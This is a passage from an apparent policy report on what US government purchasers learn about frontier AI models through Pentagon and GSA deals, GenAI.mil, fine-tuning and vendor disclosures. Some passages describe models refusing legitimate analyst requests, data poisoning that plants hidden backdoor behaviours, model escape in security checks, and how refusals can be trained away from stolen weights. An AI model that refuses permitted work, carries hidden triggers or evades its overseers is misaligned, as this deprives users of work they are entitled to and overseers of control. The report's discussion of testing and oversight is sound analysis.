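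When the Pentagon announced the awards, Khlaaf argued that public test results already suggested the four companies' models would fall short of the usual standards for critical military work, DefenseScoop reported. Khlaaf acknowledged that experimental and research contracts don't always require testing or a risk assessment, but said these contracts needed both because the Pentagon wanted the models for critical national security problems. On this view, the government would need to run its own tests even if developers provided forecasts.

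The conflict of interest is real, but it is harder to know which way it biases the forecasts. A developer may exaggerate future dangers to make its technology sound powerful, or play them down to avoid new rules and delays. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, takes nearly the opposite view of existential risk from Khlaaf's but makes much the same complaint about evidence. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) challenges the companies to "show their work" by publicly putting numbers on their beliefs so that others can criticise them. Officials can give little weight to a forecast without evidence even if they haven't decided which critic is right about the danger.

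The best reply to Khlaaf is that some of what officials need to know exists only inside the companies. No outsider can test a half-trained model unless the developer allows it. The break-ins Khlaaf cites do suggest that developers are poor at predicting their models' behaviour, but they became known because the developers disclosed them, and an independent assessor without access to those tests would have had nothing to assess.

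The industry also claims some success at looking ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that it prepared for coming AI capabilities by setting up a system for members to share information about threats and allocating more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. This is the industry's account of itself, so Khlaaf's objection applies to it too. Of the Pentagon's four suppliers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are members, but xAI is not on the forum's list.

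No federal rule requires developers to report their training, so if the Pentagon did not pay for briefings, it might get none. A briefing from a self-interested developer is therefore worth having, provided that officials treat it as a supplier's claims. If the Pentagon skipped its own tests because a forecast was reassuring, that forecast would do more harm than having no forecast.

The Pentagon can also get more informative forecasts than the contracts require. It can ask all four suppliers the same question, such as what share of a given set of cyberattacks the best model will complete six months from now, then record the answers and compare them with what the models later do. A company that kept missing in the same direction would lose credibility, and wide disagreement between companies would show officials what to investigate further. But comparing the companies with each other would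 not expose a bias that all four share, and all four gain if the Pentagon believes it must adopt AI quickly.

The White House has since asked for an assessment from outside the companies. On 15 October 2026, its AI task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It also plans to consult frontier developers, so it will probably hear their view of the risks too.

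## What officials learn by using, testing and adapting the models

The Pentagon can check some of what developers say in briefings by trying their models itself. Most of its staff can now use commercial AI models for unclassified work through a website called GenAI.mil. The site opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The military also runs models on classified networks and has used them to help pick targets in war.

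### The 30-day target

On 9 January, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to work with suppliers so that it could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He didn't want staff using models that were "months or years old".

Public release comes at the end of a model's development. Suppose again that a developer trains a model from September to January and releases it in April. If the Pentagon met the target, its staff would have the model in May. Officials could have learned of it about 13 months earlier from the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed. Staff could measure what the model does, but the developer might well be training its successor already.

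Officials might still get some early news about models because of the target. The Pentagon's network engineers can't easily prepare for a model they know nothing about, so a supplier that hopes to meet the deadline has to tell them when the model is due and what hardware it needs. Hegseth also made fast delivery "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, which gives suppliers a reason to share such details.

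In practice the Pentagon has taken far longer than 30 days to install a product that was new to its network. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In June OpenAI expected to launch it in "early July", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). Staff got the product on 31 August, almost seven months after the announcement. A person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop that staff had received GPT-5.4 Terra and that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, would follow soon (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official who paid for ChatGPT at home could probably use a newer model there than at work. Later updates should be faster now that the secure version exists.

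Officials have occasionally had access to a model before the public did. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) describes reports that the Pentagon was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. Such access lets officials learn about a model's abilities early, but it requires the developer's consent and comes after the developer has trained the model.

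### Speed over alignment, and "any lawful use"

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. He didn't define the term or say how badly a model would have to behave before the Pentagon should delay it. He wrote that officials must eliminate "blockers" in "test and evaluation and certification", as well as in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

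There is a reasonable case for deploying models quickly, because officials can't learn how a model performs on their own work while it waits for approval, and they may learn little about this year's model from testing last year's. Hegseth wanted the military to give operators AI, gather feedback within days and improve the systems continuously. But operators can give feedback only on failures they notice, so this approach suits drafting travel forms better than choosing targets.

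The strategy also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Defense One (2026) interprets the instruction to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI.

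The "any lawful use" clause also widens what officials may test. When OpenAI signed its agreement in 2025, its usage policy ruled out weapons work, so an evaluator might have broken the terms by testing how well ChatGPT planned an air strike. The clause allows that test, but the model may still refuse to answer, and the clause doesn't oblige the developer to explain how it trained the model or what it is training now.

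### Installing a model on a government network

Staff use GenAI.mil to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, so the Pentagon can't simply add a commercial model to it. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level", and GenAI.mil operates at level 5, the highest for unclassified data.

A former defence official who took part in such work called the preparation "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which builds the model's environment, has to find enough computing power, track users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might break in or the model might get out.

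Through this work, the two agencies learn how much computing power the model needs to serve its users, what other software it depends on and where its defences are weak. The computing power needed to run a model gives a rough idea of its size, and so a very rough idea of what it took to train. Neither agency appears to have published its findings.

The security work covers the government's installation but not the developer's own data centres, which may hold other copies of the weights. Anyone who stole those copies would have much the same model, no matter how well the NSA had checked the government's cloud. So the agencies may know a good deal about how the Pentagon protects ChatGPT but little about how OpenAI does.

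Running a model in a government cloud doesn't necessarily give officials its weights. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, as saying that receiving the weights would be "a big deal" because the government could do much more with them than with access alone. Government researchers could examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them. An Anthropic official told the outlet, "we do not share our model weights", and OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't answer its questions.

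### What staff learn from everyday use

By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the number of users at 1.7 million and said that about half a million used AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Within two days, Graham reported a higher figure from another senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The counts evidently aren't precise, but use has grown greatly since the start of the administration, when, by Mazol's estimate, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

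A large number of users can come across failures that a test would miss. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one answer out of every 10,000. An evaluator who asks it 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error, but 20 million prompts would produce about 2,000 such errors. To learn from them, the Pentagon needs users to recognise and report them, or analysts to search the records.

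The government is well placed to keep such records. OpenAI has said that data processed on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government's environment and isn't used to train the company's public or commercial models (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Officials may therefore have evidence about a model's failures that its developer lacks. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether anyone studies that evidence to learn about the failures. The measures that Hegseth ordered for its AI projects cover how fast the CDAO deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Warren complained in July that the only evidence the department had offered of successful AI adoption was the amount of use.

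Staff learn which product suits which job. One defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, compared models on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". His remarks may be accurate, but he gave no scores, and he was then replacing Anthropic's models and defending that decision in public.

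A model can also look weaker than it is when officials use it on a restricted network. Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil the official couldn't connect a model to other software, use it within an email inbox or build agents for multi-step tasks. The Pentagon says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so it probably counts much simpler tools as agents than this official had in mind. An adversary who buys the commercial product faces none of these restrictions, so officials who judged the threat from their experience of GenAI.mil would underestimate it.

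### The Pentagon's capacity to test models

To test a model on military work, evaluators need realistic tasks with known answers, enough attempts to catch occasional failures, and people who can judge the results. They also have to repeat the tests when the product changes. In 2025, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. An official replied that the Pentagon "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping work, and that it was following "risk management practices". The official did not name any completed test and declined to say more.

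Shanahan called this a missed opportunity and said the CDAO should have told the public it would work with each company to understand its tests. He thought confidence in a model had to come from both the developer's internal results and the government's own tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said proper testing and risk assessment usually took much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four awards. An agency may reasonably buy a prototype to test it, so the lack of results in July 2025 doesn't show much by itself. But by then the Pentagon had weakened one of the offices that could have checked later tests.

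That office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of weapon systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said its redundant functions slowed the delivery of the best systems, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

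The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the cuts a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. The testing office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

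GAO was writing about weapons, and this office might never have reviewed a chatbot for office work, even at full strength. The cuts matter more once a model becomes part of a military system. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry point out that fluent answers with exact coordinates can lead operators to trust a model too much. They also argue that a 30-day deadline could be self-defeating, because operators will stop using a model if nobody has worked out when it fails.

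President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, calls for models to be reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it makes no office responsible for this, provides no money for it and again requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and by mid-August had made no statement about their progress.

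In her July letter, Warren asked what internal tests the Pentagon used to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task. Such comparisons are the information a buyer with several suppliers could most easily produce, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any. It may have good results that it keeps secret. But *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) suggests that the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to check military AI systems, because so many of them are proprietary.

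Test results can also go out of date without warning. Khlaaf gave the example of Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025 after xAI had changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. An evaluator testing the same weights a week earlier would have seen different behaviour. Officials therefore need to know when a supplier changes the instructions or filters around a model, as well as when it releases a new model.

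### Adapting a model for government work

What officials learn depends on how developers change their products for government customers. All three products on GenAI.mil are modified versions of public models, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Some changes are to the systems around the model, such as separate servers, access controls and filters, and officials would learn nothing about training from them. Vincent describes the versions that staff began using in late August as "military-tuned", but neither the companies nor the Pentagon has explained how much the underlying models were retrained.

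In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It said that it had built them using feedback from government customers, and that they refused less often when working with classified material. OpenAI's agreement covers testing and refining its mission models, though both the company and the Pentagon deny that the final contract asks for models that rarely refuse. According to The Intercept, all four companies' contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

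Officials can test a model before and after fine-tuning to learn how much its unwanted refusals fall. A commercial model may refuse to summarise a captured bomb-making manual for an intelligence analyst who has a good reason to ask. Suppose officials write 1,000 legitimate requests of this kind and the model refuses 150. The developer's engineers then fine-tune it on examples of the answers officials want, and it refuses 20 of 1,000 new requests. Officials also have to check that the model still refuses requests it should refuse and hasn't become worse at other tasks.

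After a few such rounds, officials would know how often the model refuses, how easily a modest amount of training changes that, and what side effects follow. This would help them estimate what an enemy could do with stolen weights, since the enemy could remove refusals in much the same way.

Fine-tuning exposes officials only to the last stage of training. It starts after pre-training and usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that pre-training does. Officials can take part in every round of fine-tuning without learning what data went into the main training run, how long it lasted or how much computing power it used. They also might not hear that the developer had begun the next run. They may not even see the fine-tuning if the company does it on its own servers and returns the finished model.

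Officials sometimes can't tell which part of the product they are changing. A refusal may come from the model's weights or from a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. OpenAI says that under its classified agreement it keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards and runs and updates the classifiers itself. It also says it doesn't supply models without safety training. A Pentagon evaluator who got a refusal might need OpenAI's engineers to explain the cause.

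Problems from the main training run can also remain after adaptation. Khlaaf warned that an attacker could plant harmful text in the web data that developers use, or hide a behaviour in a model that appears only in specific circumstances. Officials could test such a model thoroughly and miss the behaviour unless they happened to recreate those circumstances. To look for the cause, they would need access to the training data or the weights. Khlaaf also warned that outsiders might be able to extract secret military data from the answers of a model fine-tuned on it.

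### Company engineers in military units

Under its amended agreement, OpenAI can place engineers with military units. These engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", where they help government staff install and use the system. OpenAI says the engineers have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will also take part.

An on-site engineer can explain things that users can't work out alone. If a planner found that the model kept losing track of units in a long order, the engineer might know whether the cause was the model, the search tool that fed it documents or the phrasing of the request. The engineer might also mention that the next version, not yet released, handled long documents better. But none of the published wording calls for engineers to report on their company's research, and someone who helps customers may know little about current training runs.

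Such conversations also leave the knowledge with only the people who took part. Evaluators in Washington may never hear about a fault that an engineer fixes for one command unless someone writes it down and is free to pass it on. The company's engineers also learn which tasks matter to the military and where the product disappoints, and they can use some of that in later models, subject to the rules on classified information.

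### The classified networks

The May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover the Pentagon's cloud systems at impact levels 6 and 7, which hold classified information. Mazol said in September that the department would deploy frontier models across its secret and top secret networks and in special access programmes, which restrict access even further. Use on these systems could teach officials the most about how models handle intelligence and operations, since both OpenAI and the Pentagon say they don't want staff to use GenAI.mil for combat.

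Officials can't learn the same things from all eight suppliers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, train frontier models themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are major cloud companies, so officials may deal with them mainly about hosting. Nvidia makes chips but has also released open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the Pentagon could study and retrain those models without asking permission. SiliconANGLE noted in May that it was unclear which products the agreements covered.

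Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model when it signed with the Pentagon. Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to choose it. Officials either tested an unreleased model, and so learned about it before any ordinary customer could, or chose a supplier for secret military work based on its plans.

Kane and Chaudhry say that the number of suppliers authorised on the most highly classified networks has risen from one to eight, but that the Pentagon hasn't added enough evaluators, equipment or lawyers to match. With more suppliers, officials can compare models, but they also have to test each supplier's models, updates and safeguards. On its classified system, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and says that its classifiers let it "independently verify" that the military stays within the agreed limits. It may therefore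 know about misuse or blocked requests before Pentagon evaluators do.

Officials have learned from running so many models how much computing power the models need, which briefings might have played down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to cut the cost of running models by choosing the right size for each job. The Pentagon can measure that cost on its own systems, but it still depends on developers' disclosures to know how much computing power went into training the models.

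## Government-wide purchasing deals and the documents that come with them

The Pentagon negotiated directly with four developers and runs some of their models on its own networks. Civilian agencies mostly order finished products through GSA, so they learn about the models from documents and from what their staff notice in daily use. In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, which state and local governments can also buy from, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The OneGov deals that made these products almost free began the same month.

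### Frontier models for a dollar or less

| Developer | Announced | Product and price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise, $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Claude, $1 per agency | Up to one year |
| Google | August 2025 | Gemini for Government, $0.47 per agency | Until the end of 2026 |
| xAI | September 2025 | Grok, $0.42 per agency | 18 months |

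GSA also announced in September 2025 that agencies could use Meta's Llama models, which are free because anyone can download the weights. An agency could study these models more closely than the other four products, but by then Llama was no longer among the best models.

Agencies got roughly what a large company could buy. GSA announced that ChatGPT came with 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models, training and a user community. It said that Anthropic offered technical support and "continuous updates as new capabilities are released", and that Google's package combined Gemini with search, video generation and ready-made agents. None of the three announcements mentions briefings on future models or unpublished test results, and an agency that gets updates on release learns about a new model at the same time as every other customer.

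GSA removed Anthropic from civilian purchasing in early 2026, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In September 2026, GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI that replaces the flat fee with a charge for each token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, at a 50% discount. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order or commitment to spend. GSA expected the agreement to run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. It called the deal the first in a new phase of OneGov and invited other AI companies to follow.

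Metered bills show an agency how much each job uses, which it can compare with the value of the work. The agency learns little about the developer from them. Because a company can sell below cost or at a large profit, the price of a token is a loose guide to what the model costs to run, and an even looser guide to what it cost to train.

### Why a near-free product gives the buyer little leverage

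If 400 agencies had ordered ChatGPT at $1 each, OpenAI would have earned $400. Threatening to withhold payment would therefore have given an official little leverage to get a fuller answer if the company was vague about how it had tested the model.

OpenAI and its rivals evidently made these deals to gain federal users, not for the fee. GSA puts the savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees the deals cover. The companies gave up less than that, since many agencies would never have paid full price. In return, federal staff learned to use the companies' products and built them into their work. Agencies that rely on a product this way will probably want to keep it when the offer ends.

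The buyer also has little bargaining power because ChatGPT Enterprise is a standard product that OpenAI sells to many other customers. To give one agency unpublished test results, OpenAI would have to prepare the documents, have lawyers clear them and decide who could see them, and other customers might then ask for the same. A company might do this to win a $100 million contract, but probably wouldn't for a $1 contract. The official who places the order may not deal with the developer, since GSA has already settled the terms.

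GSA has more influence than the agencies it buys for, especially before it signs or renews a deal, because it controls easy access to millions of potential users. The September 2026 agreement with OpenAI includes GSA's own AI terms, which the 2025 announcement did not mention. By then OpenAI stood to earn substantial revenue from federal use, so it had more reason to accept conditions.

The low prices also drew bid protests, in which rival sellers formally challenge a government purchase. A seller that must cover its costs can hardly compete with a product priced at a dollar. But GAO, which decides many protests, has long held that an agency may accept a fixed price below the seller's cost if the seller can do the work. The protests concerned the fairness of the purchase, so even a successful one would not have obliged a developer to disclose more about its models. The protests did not stop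 the programme, and GSA was still renewing deals a year later.

### What the budget office tells agencies to collect

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management rules for agencies, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. Neither covers national security systems.

The first, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of the data behind it and the harm it could do. The agency must then keep monitoring the system. If officials can't see the code, weights or data, they can test the product by sending it questions and checking the answers.

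This work helps answer the first two of the six questions, what the released model can do and how it fails, but only for the agency's own task. A benefits office might find that a model misreads 3% of handwritten claims without learning whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Many ordinary chatbot uses, such as drafting letters, aren't high-impact and don't require these tests.

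The second memo, M-25-22, covers buying. Agencies must forbid vendors to train commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid depending on one vendor, and write contracts that let them monitor performance. The memo also directs agencies to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features. This notice would give officials some information on the third question, what is coming next, but only when the feature was nearly ready. M-25-22 applied to solicitations from about the start of October 2025, after GSA had announced its first OneGov deals.

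A third memo grew out of a political dispute about chatbots. In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB explained how to apply them in M-26-04, issued in December 2025. It has agencies obtain at least four things from a vendor:

- a usage policy;
- a model, system or data card;
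- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

The card is the most informative of the four. It helps with the first two questions and sometimes partly addresses the fourth with a short account of the model's training, though this describes a finished run and may omit the computing power used. The usage policy lists what the developer forbids, which may hint at what the developer thinks the model can do. User guidance helps mainly with the first question. The feedback route carries information from the government to the vendor, so an agency learns about failures from it only by keeping its own copy of the complaints.

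Leading developers already publish most of this material, so an agency that buys directly from one of them learns little from the minimum. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the system prompt. But the executive order directs officials to avoid requiring weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, which discourages them from asking for the information that developers don't publish.

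System prompts may also be less informative than they look. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such prompts and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. It warns that rules based on prompts can create a "false sense of control". An official could read an instruction telling a model to be neutral and still not know how often the model follows it, and the agency would have to test the model to find out.

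### What a security authorisation covers

Agencies also need to know whether a cloud service will protect their data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses this once for the whole government. An assessor checks the service's security controls, such as limits on who can log in, encryption of data and procedures for responding to a break-in. The provider must keep reporting on its security after approval. The highest level of authorisation requires about 400 controls. According to GSA's 2025 announcements, Google's cloud products have authorisation at that level, and Claude for Government supports work that requires it.

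Authorisation is often slow, so AI companies have sold their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services while waiting for their own authorisation, FedScoop reported. Much of the security evidence for those purchases describes the cloud company's systems.

The FedRAMP file is the most relevant of these documents to the fifth question, how well developers protect the weights. The controls that protect government data on an authorised server also make any copy of the weights stored there harder to steal. But the FedRAMP assessment, like the NSA's checks on GenAI.mil, covers the hosting service and not the developer's own data centres.

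### GSA's contract clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed far more demanding terms for AI bought through its contracts. The draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Anthropic had objected to such a condition in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The Pentagon had already ordered similar language for its own contracts.

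The draft also said a system must not refuse requests because of the company's "discretionary policies", though the company would not have to retrain the model or change its weights. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced only its own rules, but a model that had learned to refuse during training could have continued to do so.

Other terms dealt with information directly. The contractor would have to:

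- name every AI system it used for the contract within 30 days of the award;
- provide existing documents on request, including system cards, known biases and limitations, and performance figures;
- show a summary of the steps a system took to reach an answer, including which model handled the request and why;
- report security incidents within 72 hours;
- report within seven days any change it found that made answers noticeably more biased or less truthful, or weakened safeguards;
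- make a reasonable effort to let the agency try a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days before replacing it, or 15 days for a minor version;
- let the government run its own automated tests at any time.

The right to run tests is the most valuable of these, because the results don't depend on the vendor's account of its product. The draft also kept developers from training on the test questions, which they could do with the Pentagon's test datasets. The government would own the tests and could keep them secret, and the contractor could not use government data for training. An agency could therefore run the same 500 questions on each new version and trust that a better score reflected a better model.

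The trial period reveals only a little about upcoming models. An agency gets a few weeks to find out whether a replacement breaks its software, long after the developer has finished the training run. The documents would mostly be ones the company already had, so an official could not use this term to order a new test. A catch-all provision covered other information needed to evaluate "the AI system's performance, risks, and effectiveness", meaning the product the agency had bought. Nothing in the draft required a company to report its current training runs or its internal use of unreleased models. Its incident rule might not have covered a theft of weights from a research cluster if the theft didn't affect the government's system.

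Industry objected to the clause. GSA had planned to add it to its schedules in March or April, but postponed this when companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA issued a new draft on 17 June, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) gave the public until 3 August to respond.

The June draft replaced the "any lawful" licence with one limited to the contract's purposes (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The exemption matters more than the licence for officials who want to know how developers train their models, because a company can plausibly call its training data, methods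 and computing budget trade secrets.

The duties in the June draft would have applied to the whole supply chain, including developers with no government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). This could have helped agencies that buy through resellers, who may know little about the models they sell. But a company that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor is using them. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the wording on unbiased AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

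GSA issued the clause's final wording at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA planned to add it to its schedules on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come.

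The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated tests and the seven-day notice of harmful changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says it also keeps access to successor models. The government can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. These rights don't depend on the price, so an agency that pays very little can still use them. The supply-chain duties now cover only subcontractors that handle government data. Will does not report that the "any lawful" licence has returned.

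Most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles" has been removed, but officials can still ask for related documents and testing methods. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the government's right to look for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define. The clause also lets officials test for any other factor they choose. An agency could use this to measure how often a model invents legal citations, or to pressure a company whose model gives answers an official dislikes.

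### Whether vendors' own reports inform buyers

Except for the government's own tests, most of this paperwork depends on vendors describing their products honestly and in enough detail. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works for state and local governments. It studies the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, created the form and keeps a registry of completed copies.

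The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each form on a three-point scale, from minimal to substantive disclosure, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They also compared the answers to each question across forms, looking for patterns in what vendors included and left out.

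Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test. A buyer can't tell from this whether the questions were hard or resembled the agency's work. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products either.

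The interviews help explain the gaps. Several vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, since potential customers could search the registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Some didn't know the answers to questions about training because they had built their products on another company's model. Not every buyer wanted technical detail. One city official said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

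So buyers could learn from the forms what a product was meant to do, but the descriptions of how it was built and how well it worked were closer to marketing. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, the agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. An agency employee said that one vendor had answered openly because it trusted that the questions weren't a trap. The researchers advise governments not to base rigorous technical evaluations on the forms, and expect that effective oversight will also need independent audits, pilot projects and testing.

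The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true, and the study did not test whether better forms led to better purchases. The vendors in the sample also chose to take part in the coalition's work, so they may be more willing than others to share information.

### How far the local evidence applies to federal purchases

All nine vendor interviewees worked for firms with 200 employees or fewer, most of them with 50 or fewer. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, trained the models they sell, so they can't claim not to know what is in the training data, and they publish test results in their model cards. The 39 forms therefore probably understate what a federal buyer can learn about a frontier model's performance. The same inference doesn't extend to training data, because Bommasani and colleagues found systemic opacity about it among the leading developers too.

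Federal buyers can also offer vendors more confidentiality. Vendors filled in the FactSheets expecting competitors to read them, whereas GSA promised in its March draft not to disclose confidential documents unless the law required it. With that protection, a developer might share test results that it would not put in a public registry. The study can't show how much more, because the researchers did not compare public forms with confidential ones.

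A developer hoping to turn a cheap federal trial into years of metered sales has at least as much reason to present its model well as a small firm selling permit software to a city. Many federal offices may also lack people who can tell whether a test score is meaningful, although the government as a whole has far more technical expertise than a town of 20,000.

The findings apply most directly when a federal agency buys from a contractor that built its product on another company's model. A company that sells a benefits chatbot based on GPT may know no more than the agency does about how OpenAI trained the model. GSA's clause requires the contractor to vet its subcontractors and show that they comply, but the contractor can't pass on information that the developer hasn't shared.

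## Who may see, keep and act on what a purchasing office learns

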